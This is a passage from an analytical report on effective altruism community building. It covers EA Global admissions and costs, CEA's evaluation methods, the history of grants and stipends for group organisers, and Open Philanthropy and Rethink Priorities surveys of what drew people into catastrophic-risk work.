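Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at the time, replied that the event was mainly for one-on-one conversations, and that newcomers would often do better to learn the basics first. He said the people attendees most wanted to meet might be less eager to come to an open event. He added that admissions also let CEA keep out people who had caused trouble before, and that a two-tier app would make some attendees feel like second-class citizens. Newcomers could go to EAGx, which he said would serve nearly 5,000 people that year. In a survey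 after the San Francisco conference, 53% of respondents wanted the same number of attendees, 34% wanted more and 14% wanted fewer, though Nathan pointed out that only people who got in had answered.

Nathan also said that attendees weren't taking anyone else's place, because CEA admitted everyone above a fixed bar. CEA had been telling applicants otherwise, and people who believed it had stayed away to leave room for others. A reader quoted an acceptance email that asked people who couldn't come to let CEA give their spot to another applicant, and the admissions page gave limited space as the most common reason for rejection. Nathan corrected both the email and the page.

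Alexander then made a rough estimate with invented numbers. Suppose CEA rejects 1,000 people a year. If 5% of them leave EA in anger or discouragement, and another 5% drift away but would have stayed after a good conference, the movement loses 100 people a year. Nathan answered that an internal report had found a relatively small discouragement effect, and that CEA worried more about people who never applied.

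Oliver Habryka, who had once run EA Global, thought admissions were one of the few ways left to steer how EA grows, and expected to stop attending if the event became open. One commenter replied that CEA had rejected them, then accepted them once they had an internship at an EA organisation, though they themselves had not changed. Forum user Fermi Dirac Distribution questioned CEA's description of the audience and quoted a report of three undergraduates who got into the 2022 London conference after 30 to 40 hours of engagement with EA, compared with the 28 or so hours that CEA's online introductory course takes.

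CEA responded in *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* (2022) that it received thousands of applications, that many of its judgements were subjective, and that it would rarely give individual feedback or join long public discussions. It had already declined to publish detailed criteria, partly because applicants could then write what it wanted to hear. A critic objected that CEA still kept its policies private but had stopped answering criticism.

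Later figures support part of Alexander's case. In 2024 CEA approved about 84% of applications, more than many readers had guessed, but applications had fallen for two years in a row. Harling suspected that many people who clearly met the bar were not applying, some because they thought it was high and others because they worried about the cost to CEA. From 2024, CEA also asked for less knowledge of EA from people with a lot of work experience.

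It is harder to say whether an open conference would work. EA Global grew by 28% in 2025 and satisfaction rose, so size alone does not seem to make the conference worse. But CEA says it kept the same admissions bar that year, and Nathan's main worry was about who would come without one.

### Spending and cuts

Critics also asked why a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness spent so much on its own conferences. Nathan (2023), in *How much do EAGs cost and why*, reported that each EA Global in 2022 and 2023 cost between $2 million and $3.6 million, or $1,500 to $2,500 per person. Salaries and other overheads would add about 25%.

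Nathan attributed the high costs more to the venues than to luxury. Only about four venues in the Bay Area suited an event of 1,500 people, and most large venues require organizers to use their caterers, with a minimum spend. In Boston, three meals and a few snacks were going to cost $550,000. Suppliers charged $1,000 to rent one laptop for a week. CEA had booked most of these venues before FTX collapsed, but it booked Boston afterwards, and Nathan regretted not thinking harder about that decision.

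One commenter expected that $2,000, the cost of one conference attendee, would hire a London pub for an evening for about 100 people. That is 1% of the conference's cost per person, and the commenter bet that guests would get more than 1% of the benefit. A member of CEA's events team replied that experts will travel to address hundreds of people but not a small group, and that job seekers need to meet a wide range of people. Another commenter suggested that connections grow with the square of attendance, but someone else pointed out that this is too generous because a weekend has a limited number of half-hour meeting slots. A larger conference mostly gives attendees a better choice of meetings, and each doubling in size probably helps less than the last.

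CEA then cut costs. It dropped most dinners, found cheaper venues or negotiated harder, and recorded fewer talks. Venue and catering for the London conference fell from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024. Attendees also covered a larger share of costs, 16% in 2024 compared with 4.7% in 2023. After subtracting what attendees paid, the average cost per person fell from about $1,900 in 2023 to $1,300 in 2024, and London in 2025 cost about $850. London is cheaper than the American events, so comparing its 2025 figure with the earlier averages overstates the fall for the whole series. CEA also hired someone to do production work that it used to contract out. If the later figures leave out salaries, as Nathan's did, a little of the saving has only moved to another budget.

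Attendees' ratings rose in 2024 and their average number of connections fell only slightly, so the extra meals and stages that were cut had evidently added little.

### What CEA measures

CEA surveys attendees just after each conference and again a few months later.

| Measure | What CEA asks | Recent result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood to recommend | Would you recommend EA Global to a friend or colleague with similar interests? (0–10) | 9.07, London 2025 | Whether anyone did anything different afterwards |
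| New connections | How many people did you meet whom you could comfortably ask for a favour? | 9.05 each, Bay Area 2024 | Whether anyone ever asks for the favour |
| Impactful connections | How many of those might speed up your path to impact? | 4.15 each, Bay Area 2024 | It is a guess made within days |
| Value of time | How did this compare with what you would otherwise have done? | About 6 times better, 2024 | Attendees have to imagine the alternative |
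| Follow-up survey | What concrete results came from the event? | Individual stories | Slow changes, and most attendees |

Low response rates make all of these surveys less reliable. About a third of attendees answered the London survey in 2025, and 22% answered the Bay Area one in 2024. Only 5–10% answer the follow-up survey, and people who got a job through a conference have more reason to reply than people who got nothing from it. CEA also doesn't judge conferences by connections alone. Virtual conferences produce about half as many connections per person as in-person ones, at far lower cost. Nathan said that CEA might run only virtual conferences if it cared only about connections per dollar, but his intuition was that they lead to fewer big career changes.

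The follow-up stories come closest to showing a counterfactual effect, because some attendees estimate what would have happened without the conference. After the 2024 London conference, one person became co-director of a national EA group and estimated a 50% chance that they would have applied anyway. An animal welfare organisation received about $35,000 from a donor, and its representative thought they had only a 5% chance of meeting that donor otherwise. But these surveys take place three or four months after the conference, too early to capture a path like Harling's. Other surveys ask people years later what influenced them. In one survey of people working on catastrophic risks, 12% named conferences as a main influence.

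James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, from the committee behind EAGxAustralia 2023, attempted a more rigorous test in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months later, and compared them with people who had not gone. They found no statistically significant difference in attitudes or behaviour. CEA's events team replied in a comment that the sample was probably too small, that EAGx aims for concrete changes of plan rather than more online engagement, and that much of the value comes from a few cases.

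That is a reasonable defence, but it also means the averages CEA publishes can't show whether a conference was worth the money. Suppose a conference costs $850 per attendee and leads one attendee in 100 to move into much more useful work. Each move then costs $85,000, far less than the $250,000 at which EA organisations valued three years of a junior hire. If the true rate is one in 1,000, each move costs $850,000. A survey that 5–10% of attendees answer can't distinguish between these two rates.

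Critics have pressed CEA on evaluation for years. A commenter on *Red teaming CEA's community building work* noted that CEA had promised public reviews of several other programmes and then put them off. CEA lists two of those failures among its mistakes. In January 2026 it hired Rory Fenton to build an internal evaluation team, with career changes and donations as a top priority.

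## Grants and pay for group organisers

A local group meets all year and needs someone with the time to run it. That person was usually a volunteer until February 2018, when CEA launched its Community Building Grants. In *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018), it offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000. By default, a full-time organiser would get $35,000 for a year's living costs and another $10,000 for the group.

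The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had previously decided against paying full-time group organisers, because the best ones could usually do something else valuable with their time. People also rarely start a second EA group in a city that already has one, and a salary would make the first group even harder to replace. By 2018, CEA thought the movement had grown enough to keep full-time organisers busy and had more money than talented people. A few established groups also seemed to achieve far more than the average one, so CEA decided to concentrate its funding on a small number of groups.

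### Where the grants went

By October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2018) had made 22 grant offers totalling $623,000, an average of about $28,000. Eighteen went to people working on their own group and four to projects or general expenses. CEA spent more than it had planned, mostly because the applicants were better than expected. It imagined that within a few years the movement might have the equivalent of 50 full-time local organisers, and that their groups might send more than 100 members a year into high-priority jobs.

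CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) lists the renewals made a year later. Cambridge got funding for the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff for a year, Oxford for 1.6, and the Czech national group for 1.9 plus a community space. Geneva and Sweden got shorter extensions. Some grants paid for no staff. A community space in Berkeley received $14,000 towards its rent, after CEA had turned down an earlier application for lack of data.

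Harri Besceli, who managed the programme from 2018 to 2021, said it made about 30 grants a year, totalling about $1 million. Much of the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) money came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, which gave it $1,755,921 in September 2019 for general support and for these grants. In August 2020 CEA stopped taking new applications so that it could improve how it assessed them. It hoped to reopen around January 2021 but missed that date.

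### What a paid organiser does

Volunteers can run a fellowship and a weekly meeting. Paid organisers mostly add career advice, larger events and help for other groups. The Swedish national group employed Simon Holm as its university specialist from March to December 2022. He visited welcome fairs, gave introductory lectures, ran courses and tried to ensure that student groups replaced leaders who graduated. In *University Specialist Recommendations*, Holm counted 15 active members across six universities early in the year and 22 at the end. Two of the groups did not grow.

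Holm was 65% certain of having made a significant difference, but "closer to clueless" about whether the same money could have done more elsewhere. The 65% estimate may be too high, since the second count, unlike the first, came just after the autumn recruiting season. Holm suggested watching Gothenburg, where the group had CEA's remote mentoring but almost no contact with the specialist.

A paid group in Barcelona reported more growth, from about 20 active members in 2023 to about 50 in 2025, while its highly engaged members rose from about 12 to about 20. In *The reality of long-term EA community building*, the group's organisers, Melanie Brennan and Anthony Lara, describe nearly three years of work for which they were paid the equivalent of at most 1.2 full-time salaries. They also helped start an AI safety group and a student group, advised the relaunch of the Madrid group and held Spain's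 first national retreat, for 22 people. One member gave talks on alternative proteins for the group and later became an analyst at the Good Food Institute, which promotes them.

National groups also do administrative work that student clubs would not take on. EA Germany runs a career programme, organises EAGxBerlin and acts as the legal employer for people working on other projects.

### How CEA judged its grants

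In 2018, CEA decided to judge grants mainly by group members' careers. In the first year, it would count members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. After that, it would count members who went on to work in those areas. CEA based its list of roles on 80,000 Hours' priority paths but made it somewhat broader.

A commenter on the forum version of the announcement objected that this list consisted mostly of existential risk, jobs at EA organisations and earning to give. A member who left an ordinary job to work on global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would apparently not count, though 54% of respondents to the latest EA survey had put one of those four causes first. The commenter thought the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was offering organisers money to accept its view of which causes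 matter most. CEA replied that it planned to count anyone working at an organisation on the 80,000 Hours job board, which covered global poverty and animal welfare, and to consider other cases individually.

In practice, individual cases became central. While running the programme, Besceli explained that in a good case the member had a large opportunity to do good and the group had greatly influenced it. Evidence of the opportunity could be an offer from an organisation CEA thought impactful, well-considered career plans, or a strong impression in person. To judge the group's influence, CEA relied on members saying that the group had influenced them or introduced them to EA. It also looked at the group's projects, its size and how welcoming it was.

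In 2026 Besceli called this a mistake. Organisers often gave members one-to-one career advice, and their own funding depended partly on what those members decided.

Suppose an organiser earns $45,000 a year, and each case the funder accepts raises the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points. Each accepted case is then worth $4,500 to the organiser. A student is choosing between a junior job in AI policy, which the funder will certainly accept, and a job on lead poisoning in their home country, which has a one-in-three chance of being accepted. The organiser thinks the lead poisoning job would do twice as much good, because the student has good contacts there. But persuading the student to take it would be worth only $1,500 to the organiser on average, $3,000 less than the AI policy job.

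Many organisers would give the honest advice anyway, but the incentive can still distort a group's work by influencing whom they spend time with. A student who already wants to work in AI policy is the easiest source of a case study, and the group may get credit for a career it hardly changed. Even if every organiser ignored the incentive, the funder would still tend to renew groups whose members happened to prefer the careers it recognised, and after a few rounds those groups would make up most of the programme.

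CEA anticipated much of this in its 2018 announcement. It warned that organisers might push members towards unsuitable jobs, or come to believe that career changes mattered most and stop questioning the metric. It hoped to reduce these risks by giving credit afterwards for results outside the list. Besceli found it hard to say what the effect had been, so although the incentive is well documented, there is little evidence of how organisers responded to it.

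The case for judging groups by careers is still fairly strong. Career changes were the main thing CEA was paying for, and attendance would have been an even worse measure of whether a group did any good. A funder that measured nothing would probably end up paying the organisers it liked best. With a published list, organisers knew what to aim for and donors could check the results. CEA also thought 80,000 Hours had the best research on which careers matter, so ignoring that research would have been odd.

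As CEA relied more on its own judgement, though, organisers knew less about where they stood. In 2021 it admitted that some had felt they could lose both their income and a meaningful career by failing to meet "opaque standards". In 2025 another funder declined to renew the Barcelona organisers' grant without giving concrete feedback. The organisers looked at which groups had kept or replaced their funding, and inferred that funders wanted structured courses that demonstrably lead into priority organisations. Even when funders leave their criteria vague, then, organisers have an incentive to guess and meet them.

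A better arrangement might be to guarantee organisers' pay for several years and judge the programme as a whole by career outcomes, so that no organiser's next salary depends on a particular student's decision.

### From grants to salaries

In late 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism replaced the grants for university groups with a salaried job, the Campus Specialist. It promised two years' employment, and six months' pay to anyone it dismissed early. It wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "Campus Centre" with an office and a full-time team by 2024, and told applicants that they could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

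The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ended its focus university programme in 2022. According to *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for support from others. Weekly management calls had been less useful than CEA hoped. CEA also worried that it was discouraging other organisations from trying their own ideas, and thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to pay organisers.

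Open Philanthropy funded university group organisers through its University Organizer Fellowship. Students and non-students could apply to organise groups part-time or full-time at any college or university in the world. Open Philanthropy said on its early programme page that the groups should focus on "topics relevant to improving the long-term future", such as EA, existential risk and rationality. Groups could also get funding for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

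| Programme | Who could get it | Pay in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants, 2018 | Organisers of university, city and national groups | $35,000 a year by default, in any country |
| Campus Specialist, late 2021 | Full-time staff at CEA's focus universities | $66,900–80,000 a year with no work experience |
| University Organizer Fellowship, 2022 | Undergraduates at any university | $45,000–80,000 a year, pro rata |
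| | Everyone else | $60,000–95,000 a year, pro rata |
| The same fellowship, late 2024 | Part-time undergraduates | $21–27 an hour |
| | Other part-time organisers | $25–32 an hour |
| | Full-time organisers | $5,500–7,000 a month |

Most fellows were students working 15 hours a week or less, so few of them received close to the annual figures. At 2,080 working hours a year, the 2022 range for undergraduates comes to about $22 to $38 an hour. By late 2024 the top of the range had fallen by almost 30%, while the bottom had hardly changed.

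In August 2022 Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked on the programme at Open Philanthropy, reported that they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they evaluated. Their most important criteria were open-mindedness, a strong understanding of the group's topic and enough social skill not to put people off. Bergal was wary of ambitious organisers who didn't understand the ideas well, since they could misrepresent them to more people. She preferred groups with a small core and a lot of serious discussion to groups that spent most of their time attracting members.

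Claire Zabel defended the higher pay with a rough calculation. She thought raising an organiser's wage from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. For someone who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise costs $6,750 a year, so a 5-point effect means spending $135,000 for each additional very strong group. If such a group produces ten strong members a year and an average one produces four, each extra strong member costs $22,500. If the effect is only 1 point, each costs $112,500. Zabel wasn't sure the raise would achieve the 5 points and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

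The fellowship also widened the range of groups that Open Philanthropy would fund. Zabel thought most people working on long-term risks had come to the field through EA's philosophical arguments and so tried to recruit others the same way. Someone who first learned about the dangers of AI from the evidence would probably tell people about those dangers directly. Most people already think human extinction would be terrible, so they don't need to study moral philosophy first. Zabel also expected good pay to look less strange in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs and such a group doesn't claim to know the best use of money.

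### Free spending and the end of stipends

The fellowship began during a funding boom. CEA planned to spend about $1.5 million on groups at some 75 campuses in 2022, while Open Philanthropy took over a growing share of the cost. Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, also gave money to CEA. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to strengthen the movement, stopped most of its support for student groups, as it announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, and this left campus organisers with fewer funders to apply to.

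Some people inside the movement were already uneasy about the spending. George Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, warned in 2022 that free spending could damage both EA's reputation and its judgement. Defending the spending had become a large part of Rosenfeld's first conversations with people about EA. The concern about judgement is perhaps more serious, because a student who enjoys free meals and retreats has a reason to find the arguments convincing, and an organiser with a good stipend has a reason to keep quiet about doubts. Zabel acknowledged that generous pay could attract people who only pretended to share the funder's goals, but had also heard of promising people who turned down organising because it paid too little.

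After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the first funding cuts mostly affected work outside universities. CEA's events team stopped making grants for retreats, which it had found less cost-effective than EAGx conferences. In Berlin, one of the largest city groups found good candidates for a paid community manager but had no money to hire one. A former organiser complained that CEA had withdrawn a commitment. CEA replied that it had never guaranteed the funding, and that after the collapse it preferred supporting a new country to funding another post in Germany. In late 2023, groups in Poland, the Philippines and New Zealand also lost funding abruptly.

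At the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduates who organised groups of any kind. It also stopped taking new applications from EA groups, which it passed to CEA. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, called the decision on stipends difficult. Paid organisers said in surveys that stipends had substantially increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours, and some said they could not have organised without one. But they also said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, and some were reluctant to mention them. Undergraduates in other fields were rarely paid to run a group. Rose thought organisers already had enough unusual ideas to explain and that having to justify their pay made this harder.

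This was a change from 2022, when Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy generally preferred explaining an unconventional decision to avoiding it for fear of criticism. Oliver Habryka made a similar argument in reply to Rose. If paying organisers is cost-effective, Habryka wrote, then stopping in order to look frugal wastes money, and a club about cost-effectiveness would find that awkward to explain. Zach Stein-Perlman answered that this was circular, because a funder that counts the effect on reputation may correctly conclude that stipends are not cost-effective. Another commenter, David T, added that paid students may work more than volunteers and still not be worth the cost, especially if their pay makes it harder to recruit people on altruistic grounds.

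No evaluation seems to have compared paid groups with similar unpaid ones, and nobody in this debate could cite one. Besceli had expected to evaluate the Community Building Grants by August 2019, but later put fundraising and grant decisions first and said that no public review would appear before the end of 2020. Open Philanthropy's survey is the closest substitute, but it asked people who were receiving money whether the money helped. Simply comparing the results of paid and unpaid groups would also mislead, because funders tried to pick the strongest groups. Any fair test would need to compare groups that only just got funding with groups that only just missed it.

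Pay also affects who can organise. One organiser wrote that a grant was the most important factor in letting them start a group, since they could not have combined it with their studies and a job. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, for an average of 14.5 hours a week. A third suggested a stipend based on financial need and capped at normal student wages. This would solve most of the problem for students who need paid work and address much of the concern about how paying organisers looks.

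### What organisers get now

Open Philanthropy kept the fellowship for groups on subjects such as AI safety. It continued to pay graduate students and full-time organisers of such groups, and covered expenses for undergraduates. Its stated aim also changed from one framed around the long-term future, on the first programme page, to preventing global catastrophic risks, on a late 2024 page that listed advanced AI first. The team responsible had earlier dropped the name "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and now had "Capacity Building" in its title.

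The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) mainly supports university EA groups with advice and money for expenses. In 2024 it took over the pay of two full-time university organisers, but said it was not setting up a way to pay part-time organisers, though it might later. Its Group Support Grants, which reopened in August 2025 after a two-month pause, cover snacks, books, rooms and retreats. In *Apply now Group Support Grants are back*, CEA said too few groups had applied in the past.

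The Organiser Support Programme reached 189 organisers in 34 countries in 2024. A pilot that began that July gives more intensive help to groups at ten top universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. The Centre for Effective Altruism wanted each group, by 2026–27, to produce at least eight new highly engaged people a year, have at least 50 students complete an introductory fellowship and send 15 to 20 members to conferences. Pilot universities had 235 fellowship graduates in 2025, or about 24 per group if the pilot still had ten groups, which is roughly half the target.

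The new targets look a lot like the old grant metrics. CEA told organisers not to pursue them naively, and said that although some had been overzealous in the past, "we are just pretty far from that world right now". The end of stipends reduces the pressure to do so, since a volunteer who misses a target doesn't lose an income.

City and national organisers still depend on grant renewals. In March 2026 CEA announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that EA Funds would take over evaluating these grants. The money still comes from Coefficient Giving, and only groups already in the programme can apply. CEA also ended the check-ins and the grantee retreat in its existing form. It had tried to write a standard playbook for paid groups and failed, because the best groups work differently and a group's success depends heavily on its leader. Some grantees had asked for more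 guidance, and CEA accepted that grantees would understand its funding decisions less well without regular contact.

Other groups can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which paid for the work in Barcelona. In late October 2025 the fund told the Barcelona organisers that they no longer met its bar for funding, and it reduced their budget for work already under way. They negotiated a small exit grant and looked for another funder, but by January they had given up on paid organising and begun handing the group over to volunteers. They expect the group to shrink. An organiser who commented on their account guessed that fewer than 50 people worldwide now earn their main income from building EA communities without a focus on one cause, and that perhaps fewer than 30 have done so for more than two years. In spring 2026 EA Funds was looking for one person to run both the Infrastructure Fund and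 the Community Building Grants, so a group turned down by one programme may find the same person in charge of the other.

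## Surveys of what moved people into catastrophic-risk work

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy ran similar surveys asking people already working on long-term risks how they had got there. It did so partly to evaluate its own grants, including its funding for groups. Neither survey covered people the groups had reached who did not go into this work.

### The 217 people surveyed in 2020

Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire, offering each $200 or an equal donation. Of those invited, 217 people, about 90%, responded. Rose had estimated that the questionnaire would take two hours, but later guessed that it took closer to three.

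The sample was chosen by hand. Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisors in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building to recommend people who met four conditions:

- They did longtermist work or were interested in doing it.
- The advisors thought their careers had high expected value.
- The advisors' opinion of them had risen a lot since mid-2017.
- They knew EA, or someone in it, well enough not to find such a survey strange.

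The guide for the second condition was that an advisor should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Rose acknowledged that some advisors worked at organisations the survey asked about.

In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. 44% had done their undergraduate degree at one of these universities, about three times the share in an open survey of the EA community the year before.

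Because the survey relied on opinions the advisors had recently formed of people, it also covers a limited period. It mostly left out people who had impressed the advisors for many years, and newcomers had not yet had time to impress them. The median respondent first encountered EA or related ideas in 2015, and the advisors typically took another two to four years to notice respondents. Rose concluded in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the recorded influences date from 2015 to 2018. CEA began its Community Building Grants only in 2018, so the survey mainly reflects what groups did when volunteers ran them.

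### How impact points work

Respondents went through a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with EA, and rated how each had affected them. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points". An influence earned 1 point if it slightly helped someone to have a positive impact, 3 if it helped and 10 if it helped a lot. It lost the same amounts if it hindered them. To stop enthusiastic people from dominating, nobody could choose "helped a lot" more than three times. The share of each influence was then:

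share = (sum of weight × points for that influence) ÷ (sum of weight × points for all influences)

The unweighted version counts every respondent equally, while the weighted version weights each respondent by a guess at the altruistic value of their career from a longtermist perspective. One person with a weight of 100 counts as much as five people with a weight of 20.

Weighting respondents can change which source ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Ana has a weight of 20 and gives a student group 10 points and a conference 3. Ben has a weight of 100 and gives the group 1 point and the conference 3. Without weights, the group leads by 11 points to 6. With weights, the conference leads by 360 to 300.

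Similarly, OpenAI did much better in the weighted results. Its employees tended to have high weights and to report that working there had increased their impact. People disagree about whether a job at OpenAI in 2020 reduced the risk from AI, and the weights are based on an assumption about the answer.

A committee of advisors set the weights after reading each person's CV and career plans. One advisor scored all 217 people, knowing little about most of them, and the others changed the scores they disagreed with. Rose stressed how uncertain these guesses were. Dropping the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights made little difference to the main results. This is reassuring about the least-known people, but not about the few with very large weights.

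The choice of 1, 3 and 10 is also a judgement call. A flatter scale would give more weight to things that helped many people slightly, such as a popular podcast, and less to things that changed a few lives.

Open Philanthropy used three other measures. Before seeing the list, respondents described what had most increased their expected impact since they became teenagers, then picked their top four factors. Rose counted these top-four choices as one measure and every mention in the free answers as another. For the third, respondents chose the three influences from the list that had helped them most. Rose recommended giving the four measures about equal weight, since each has different flaws.

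### What the 2020 respondents credited

| | Share of reported impact among the 34 listed items | Rough share when individual people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, blogs and other written works | 20–30% | 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | 10% |
| Conversations with specific people | Not on the list | 30% |

The right-hand column uses only the top-four choices. The categories can mislead because EA Global and EAGx, which account for most of CEA's points, count under organisations, and "Groups and discussion platforms" includes online forums as well as student groups.

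The influences that did well on several measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford), and the writings of Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The best-performing influences got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as important as the rest.

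Among groups, though, a few universities took most of the credit. Respondents mentioned 66 different groups, and Rose divided the groups' points as follows.

| | Unweighted share of groups' points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

All local groups together made up one of the 34 influences, and no influence got over 10% of the points. The groups at the four universities in the last row therefore earned at most roughly 5% of all impact points.

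Rose suggested that groups at other top universities, such as Princeton and MIT, might have room to achieve much more. Some of these groups started only in 2016 or later, which would explain part of the gap. The survey's data on where respondents studied make the suggestion less convincing. About 7% had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, which both have nearly three times as many undergraduates. Per student, MIT supplied about twice as many respondents as either. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to those of Oxford and Cambridge.

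The universities whose groups got the most credit did not produce the most respondents per student. MIT has a higher proportion of technical students, who are more likely to go into AI research whether or not they join a group, and 7% of this sample is only about 15 people. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a group like Oxford's would double the number of recruits from MIT.

Respondents first encountered the ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean of about 21, according to Open Philanthropy, and 27% were 18 or younger. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age for them to do so. But these respondents liked the ideas enough to build careers on them, so their answers can't show how other 16-year-olds would react. In 36% of cases, the first exposure involved someone they knew, such as a friend who recommended a book.

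### What people remember depends on the question

Local groups ranked first or tied for first when respondents described their influences freely, but fourth or seventh once respondents saw the list. Open Philanthropy ranked 13th or 15th in the free answers and first or second once respondents saw the list. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy would read their answers, and Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's score.

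Rose closely read the answers of a sample of 50 respondents. About 20% of them named one organisation, work or meeting place among their top four influences and later ranked a different one above it. Rose suspected that some people, when asked whether an organisation helped them, instead say whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten.

The free answers are therefore probably the better evidence, and student groups do fairly well in them. Respondents also don't seem to have been simply flattering the movement, since only about 45–50% of the top-four choices had a clear connection with EA or related ideas. The others included supportive families and a naturally altruistic temperament.

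### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal published results from the second survey in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which uses them to argue for more recruiting. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies, technical and policy organisations, and the recruiting programmes, along with promising people early in their careers. They listed their top four influences without a prompt.

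| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| CEA | 6 | 2% |

CEA's low figure excludes its conferences and the groups it supports, which are listed in separate rows. Each person could name up to four things, so someone who named both a group and a conference is counted in both rows.

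60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. This figure is the most relevant to the funder but also the hardest to interpret, because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field that almost anyone who passed through it would have encountered a grantee. Funding twice as many programmes would probably have raised the figure even if none of them had changed anyone's career.

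Bergal warned that the sample was assembled ad hoc, partly from organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and that a survey from this funder may have reminded respondents of its programmes. Bergal also warned that the influences mostly date from 2020 to 2022, before the FTX collapse had much effect and before AI became a common topic of conversation. Bergal thinks people now more often come to AI safety without going through EA first. No later round seems to have appeared, so the best available figures on what leads people into this work describe students recruited at least four years ago.

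### What the open EA Survey adds

Rethink Priorities runs a much broader survey. The invitation, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, was addressed to anyone who felt any connection to EA, "however loosely". The 2024 edition is the newest with published results and has 2,078 respondents, although not everyone answered each question. About 1,850 answered the questions on causes, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

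People most often first heard of EA from someone they knew (17.9%), from 80,000 Hours (15.8%) or from a book, article or blog post (12.7%). About 8% first heard of it from a local or university group, up from 3% in 2015. Rethink Priorities read 1,196 descriptions of these first encounters and found active outreach, such as an advertisement or a group's event, in 31.2% of them. In another 24%, people came across something that effective altruists had made, for example by searching for ethical careers. The remaining 44.8% involved no outreach.

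Groups matter more at the next stage. The survey also let people tick everything that had been important for getting them involved.

| Important for getting involved | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 59.2% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | 45.0% | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| GiveWell | 34.2% | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| A local or university group | 30.6% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
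| EAGx | Almost 15% | 23.4% | 4.6% |

The gap is even larger for EA Global than for EAGx, with 24.9% of highly engaged people ticking it, compared with 3.3% of the others. Meeting people in person may well turn mild interest into commitment, but the comparison is partly circular. The survey's examples of "considerable engagement" include attending an EA Global conference or organising a meetup, so someone who went to EA Global has a reason to choose the higher engagement level regardless of how the conference affected them.

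When asked what had most helped them have an impact in the past 12 months, 42.3% of respondents chose personal contacts, 34.1% chose 80,000 Hours, 22.9% chose EA Global or EAGx, and 18.2% chose groups. The conferences were the most common source of valuable new connections, at 31.6%. But 30.6% said that none of the options had led to such a connection, up from 19% in 2022. The answers don't explain the increase. The movement may have become less sociable, or the survey may have reached more people who are only loosely involved in it.

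The open survey is also relevant to the criticism that EA attracts people through global poverty and then moves them on to existential risk. Earlier analyses by Rethink Priorities found that about 60% of longtermists had previously put a different cause first. This finding is equally consistent with the critics' account and with people changing their minds because they found an argument convincing.

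An open invitation can skew a survey's sample. Of the people who took the 2024 survey, 18.5% came through a link from 80,000 Hours. Excluding those respondents, the share who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who found it important for getting involved falls from 59.2% to 53.2%. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* states that nobody knows how under-represented each kind of person is, so the analysis can only test how much the results change under different assumptions. People who tried EA and left could best describe what the recruiting was like when it failed, but they are presumably the least likely to answer.

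### Why success stories can't give a success rate

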